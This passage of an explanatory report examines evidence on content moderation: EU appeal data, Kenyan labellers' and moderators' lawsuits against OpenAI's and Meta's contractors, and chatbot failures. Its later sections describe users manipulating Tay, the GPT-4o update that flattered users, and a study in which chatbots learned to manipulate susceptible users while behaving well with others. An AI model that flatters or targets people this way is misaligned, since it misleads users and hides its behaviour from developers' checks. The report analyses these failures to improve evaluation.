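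Appeals look much worse for the platforms. Under the Act, users can take a dispute to an independent body, and eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. They had reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving services such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People with a good case are more likely to complain, so this doesn't mean that half of all moderation decisions are wrong. An overall error rate of 2.4% could produce a reversal rate of 52% if users with a justified complaint were 44 times as likely to pursue it as other users. Still, the platforms had kept to many of these decisions until an outsider reviewed them, so their own checks clearly miss some mistakes.

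The Act also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* examined 439 million of these records from eight very large platforms and found that software made the vast majority of the decisions and applied them uniformly across the EU. Researchers can use the records to study how quickly platforms act and how much they automate. But the database has no information on language, and platforms fill in their records inconsistently, so researchers can't use it to test whether filters make more mistakes in Maltese than in German.

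### Letting outsiders check the samples

Company figures are most convincing when they reflect badly on the company. Meta has little reason to exaggerate its wrongful removals, so its estimate that one in ten removals is wrong is good evidence of a large problem. Its claims of improvement need more checking, because a change in the rules, the reviewers or the labelling model can improve the figures without making the platform safer.

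In an outside audit, independent raters could estimate the precision of a platform's removals in one language to within about two percentage points by checking 1,000 chosen at random. They would need to see the removed posts and the surrounding conversation, which the platform could allow in a secure setting to protect users' privacy. If the raters included members of the groups under attack, the audit could also show whether the company's reviewers tend to misread posts by or about those groups. Finding missed hate speech would take a much larger sample of ordinary views, because so few of them include any.

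With access to the samples, researchers could check whether Meta's numbers are right, but they would need a comparison group to learn what caused the numbers to change. Meta is introducing its AI reviewers in stages, so it could choose at random which groups of users get them first. That would provide the comparison between human and automated review that the field studies lack.

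## Case reports of harmed reviewers and misleading feedback

Platforms publish counts of posts, views and mistakes, but these don't measure how reviewing posts affects the reviewers. A chatbot can also score well on average despite a fault that nobody thought to test for. Lawsuits, news investigations and companies' accounts of their own failures fill some of these gaps. A well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and often show how it happened, but not how common such failures are.

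### Labelling abuse for ChatGPT

The best-known case concerns workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Perrigo (2023) investigated it for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published long extracts in *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the workers contributed to a toxicity detector that it later built into ChatGPT, and to its efforts to remove toxic text from training data.

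Sama disputed the pay and the workload. The workers' figure for passages comes from three employees, as BigDATAwire notes.

| | TIME's investigation | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Average time per passage, without breaks | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

At 250 passages a shift, a worker would have had about enough time to read 500 words once, and none to think about the label. According to the extracts in Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which is six to nine times what the workers took home.

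The evidence on pay is strong because TIME saw payslips and internal documents. The evidence on health comes from four anonymous workers, all of whom described being mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Even if TIME had picked the four at random, their accounts would be compatible with any true share of scarred workers above about 47% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), and people who agree to speak to a reporter are not a random sample. But Sama itself ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, which TIME attributed to the work's traumatic nature. A fifth worker on the project, Richard Mathenge, later told TIME under his own name, "We were dealing with serious trauma." He was also one of 150 workers who voted in 2023 to form a union for African content moderators.

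Sama offered counselling, but the four workers said the sessions didn't help and were rare because of pressure to be productive. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. The failure was therefore at the labelling stage, where one company chose the text and another looked after the people reading it. A short trial would probably have exposed the problem. OpenAI could have capped the number of graphic passages per shift and had an independent clinician examine the workers before they started and again a few weeks later.

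### Facebook's moderators in Nairobi

Sama also ran Meta's first moderation centre in sub-Saharan Africa. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) traces the lawsuits that followed. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued both companies in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Meta closed the centre in January 2023, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. In March, more than 180 moderators sued over their dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

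In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026), the moderators say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while people doing the same work in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. One of them told the court that on his first day he watched a video of militants making five bound men dig their own graves before killing them. He said nobody had warned him about such material at his interview. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health. Meta also denies having employed them.

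In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports with the court. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or other conditions. *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* reports that 81% of them had severe PTSD symptoms.

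These diagnoses are much better evidence than four interviews, because a senior clinician examined 140 of the 185 claimants, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Even if none of the other 45 had severe symptoms, 61% of all the claimants would still have had them. The share could be much lower among everyone who ever worked at the centre, since people who felt well had less reason to sue.

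The diagnoses are weaker evidence about the cause. The lawyers filed them almost two years after the centre closed, and by then the claimants had lost their jobs and some had lost the right to work in Kenya. Kanyanya had no comparison group, such as people Sama had laid off from harmless labelling work. The claimants' reports also don't include a health check from before they started. An employer could have arranged one, followed by regular examinations by examiners who weren't paid per case and didn't share individual results with the employer. With those records, a court could tell which symptoms began during the work, and the company could have moved people to other work in time.

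The court has yet to decide who was responsible. In 2023 a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's own software, and ordered Facebook to provide psychiatric care. Mediation then failed. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Kenyan courts could hear both cases. Meta sought to appeal to the Supreme Court, but the labour court judge refused to pause the moderators' case in the meantime, Mwananchi reports.

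Rulings due in February 2026 didn't come, according to Capital FM (2026). In April, almost four years after Motaung sued, the court ordered one of Meta's directors and several other witnesses to face cross-examination about their written statements, which the moderators call misleading. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) quotes the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, as saying that the ruling "finally opens the door" to a full hearing.

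That month Sama also announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was selling its assets and winding down, which it blamed on lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). A judgment against Sama alone might now be worth little to the moderators, so how much they recover could depend largely on whether the court also holds Meta responsible. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

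Thirty more former workers sued Meta and Sama in 2026. They say they labelled sexual and violent material, including video from Meta's smart glasses, to train AI. They are also asking the court to cancel the nondisclosure agreements they signed. Such agreements help explain why so much of what outsiders know about these jobs comes from lawsuits.

A third Kenyan case concerns people harmed by what reviewers missed. Two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan rights group accuse Facebook of promoting hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war and of removing them too slowly or not at all. One of the researchers, Fisseha Tekle, received death threats on Facebook after writing about violence by all sides. The petitioners want Meta to hire enough moderators who know the languages and the politics. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. Even if the petitioners are right,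 Meta's worldwide prevalence figures might barely have moved. A better check would have been to estimate prevalence and recall separately for each language in the war zone.

### Moderators' health and the accuracy of their decisions

Moderators outside Kenya have also been harmed. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators in the United States. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) surveyed some 200 moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*. Those who saw distressing material more often reported more psychological distress and more secondary trauma (symptoms caused by exposure to other people's trauma). Having supportive colleagues seemed to reduce the effect.

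A survey like this includes people who aren't suing anyone, but its results depend on who chooses to answer. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 moderators are badly distressed. If 40% of them reply, and 15% of the others do, 80 of the 200 respondents will be distressed. The survey's rate will be 40%, twice the true one. The error can also go the other way, because the worst affected may have quit or may avoid anything that reminds them of the job. The overall response rate in this example is 20%, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show which way the result is skewed. Surveys that recruit volunteers online often have no response rate, since nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. The link between exposure and distress is harder to explain away than the overall rate, though distressed people may remember more of the bad material.

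None of this evidence links a reviewer's health to the accuracy of that reviewer's decisions. Distress could make people skim and miss abuse, or it could make them see threats in harmless posts. The experiments on fatigue used much shorter sessions than a moderator's shift. A simple comparison of distressed and healthy moderators wouldn't show whether distress affects accuracy, because the distressed ones may have had the hardest queues.

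It is also unclear how quotas and pay affect the accuracy of labels. Sama's workers on the OpenAI project could earn extra for both accuracy and speed, but long or ambiguous passages are hard to label both quickly and accurately. Documents filed by the thirty workers show a seven-hour schedule with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. From January 2026, the working day rose to eight hours and 26 minutes, and the break fell to 30 minutes. Only the companies could find out whether more labels were wrong afterwards. Turnover probably affects accuracy too, since new reviewers need time to learn a policy, and Meta attributes changes in measured prevalence to the way it trained reviewers in its own reports.

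A company could measure the effect of tiredness cheaply. It would slip posts with carefully checked labels into the queue at random times and compare decisions from the first and last hours of a shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%, it would need about

7.85 × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 900 hidden posts in each period

or nine per period from each of 100 reviewers. Randomly assigning teams to lower quotas for a month would test the effect of speed in the same way. Neither test would require anyone to read more abuse, since the hidden posts could take the place of others.

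### Chatbots and hostile users

Paid raters have instructions and a supervisor, but a chatbot that learns from the public also learns from people who want it to misbehave. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. In *Learning from Tay's Introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a weakness in the system. Users could also get Tay to repeat their words. Some of its worst posts simply repeated what users had written, and Lee's account doesn't distinguish these from things Tay had learned.

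Either way, there were too few checks between a stranger's message and Tay's public reply. Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users, but people who volunteer to try out a chatbot are mostly friendly. Microsoft could have had staff check a sample of users' messages before Tay learned from them, and tested each updated version on hostile prompts before letting it post.

Meta was more careful with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the US public in August 2022. Users could press thumbs up or down and give a reason, and Meta planned to use the conversations to improve later versions. Within days the bot had repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. It had learned these things before the trial, not from trolls during it, so the failure was in the training data and the testing before release. Meta's researchers had already shown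 in 2020 how paid attackers can draw out such replies, and more test attacks about politics and conspiracy theories might have exposed the gaps in BlenderBot's safeguards.

Meta reported that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate. A quarter of the participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 messages, so the figure represents roughly 290 replies. An insult and a conspiracy theory about Jews are weighted equally in this figure. A user who had worked hard to get an offensive reply might also have given it a thumbs up.

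For feedback like this to be useful, developers have to tell helpful users from malicious ones. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared ways of doing so in *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-adversarial Case*. The methods that worked best judged users by their whole record instead of judging each piece of feedback separately. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a tenth of users are malicious and contradict a trusted label 80% of the time, while honest users do so 20% of the time. After one contradiction, the odds that the user is malicious are

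(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.44, or a probability of 31%

After five contradictions in a row, the probability is 99%.

The second figure is valid only if an honest user's disagreements are unrelated to each other. They are related when the user consistently rejects the majority's view of a reclaimed slur, so this method can exclude sincere people just as hidden test questions can. A developer could guard against that by checking whether the disagreements are spread over many subjects or concentrated on one.

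### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback can also mislead a developer when every user is honest. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

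OpenAI trains its models with rewards from several sources, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs down often indicates that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan and the total reward is

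main reward + w × thumbs reward

| | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

Flattery scores higher than the alternative once w is above 0.8. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to flatter this user or not, and the drift-penalty weight is 0.1. Under the RLHF training formula given earlier, the best-scoring chatbot would then flatter the user 18% of the time when w is 0.5 and 73% of the time when w is 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest change in weights can reverse a chatbot's behaviour without anyone intending it.

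Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured flattery, so it followed the users' preference and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check for this fault. Like the thumbs reward, it measured much the same thing, whether users liked the reply, in the same sort of people, so a bad reply that scored well on one was likely to score well on the other. Training a model on Perspective's scores and then grading it with Perspective has the same weakness. A better test would have presented the model with bad plans and false beliefs and had people who hadn't written them judge whether its answers were honest.

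OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when a model's metrics are good. It also promised to test models for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions and offer an optional early trial to users who want to give feedback. These changes rightly focus on the release decision, but whether they work depends on how OpenAI responds when a few testers are uneasy about a model that the public likes.

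OpenAI's account is limited evidence because the company released several changes together, including some to how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations. It says only that the thumbs reward probably contributed. To find out how much, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without that reward. Shapira and colleagues found that ordinary reward models often favour agreement, which makes the explanation more believable but also means that flattery can appear without any thumbs data.

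In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate the users who were open to it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots could learn to identify them and behave well with everyone else, so the manipulation would hardly show in an average rating over all users.

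No toxicity filter would have stopped the GPT-4o update. If someone tells ChatGPT they plan to give up their savings and it warmly praises their courage, the reply contains nothing rude, hateful or threatening for a filter to catch.
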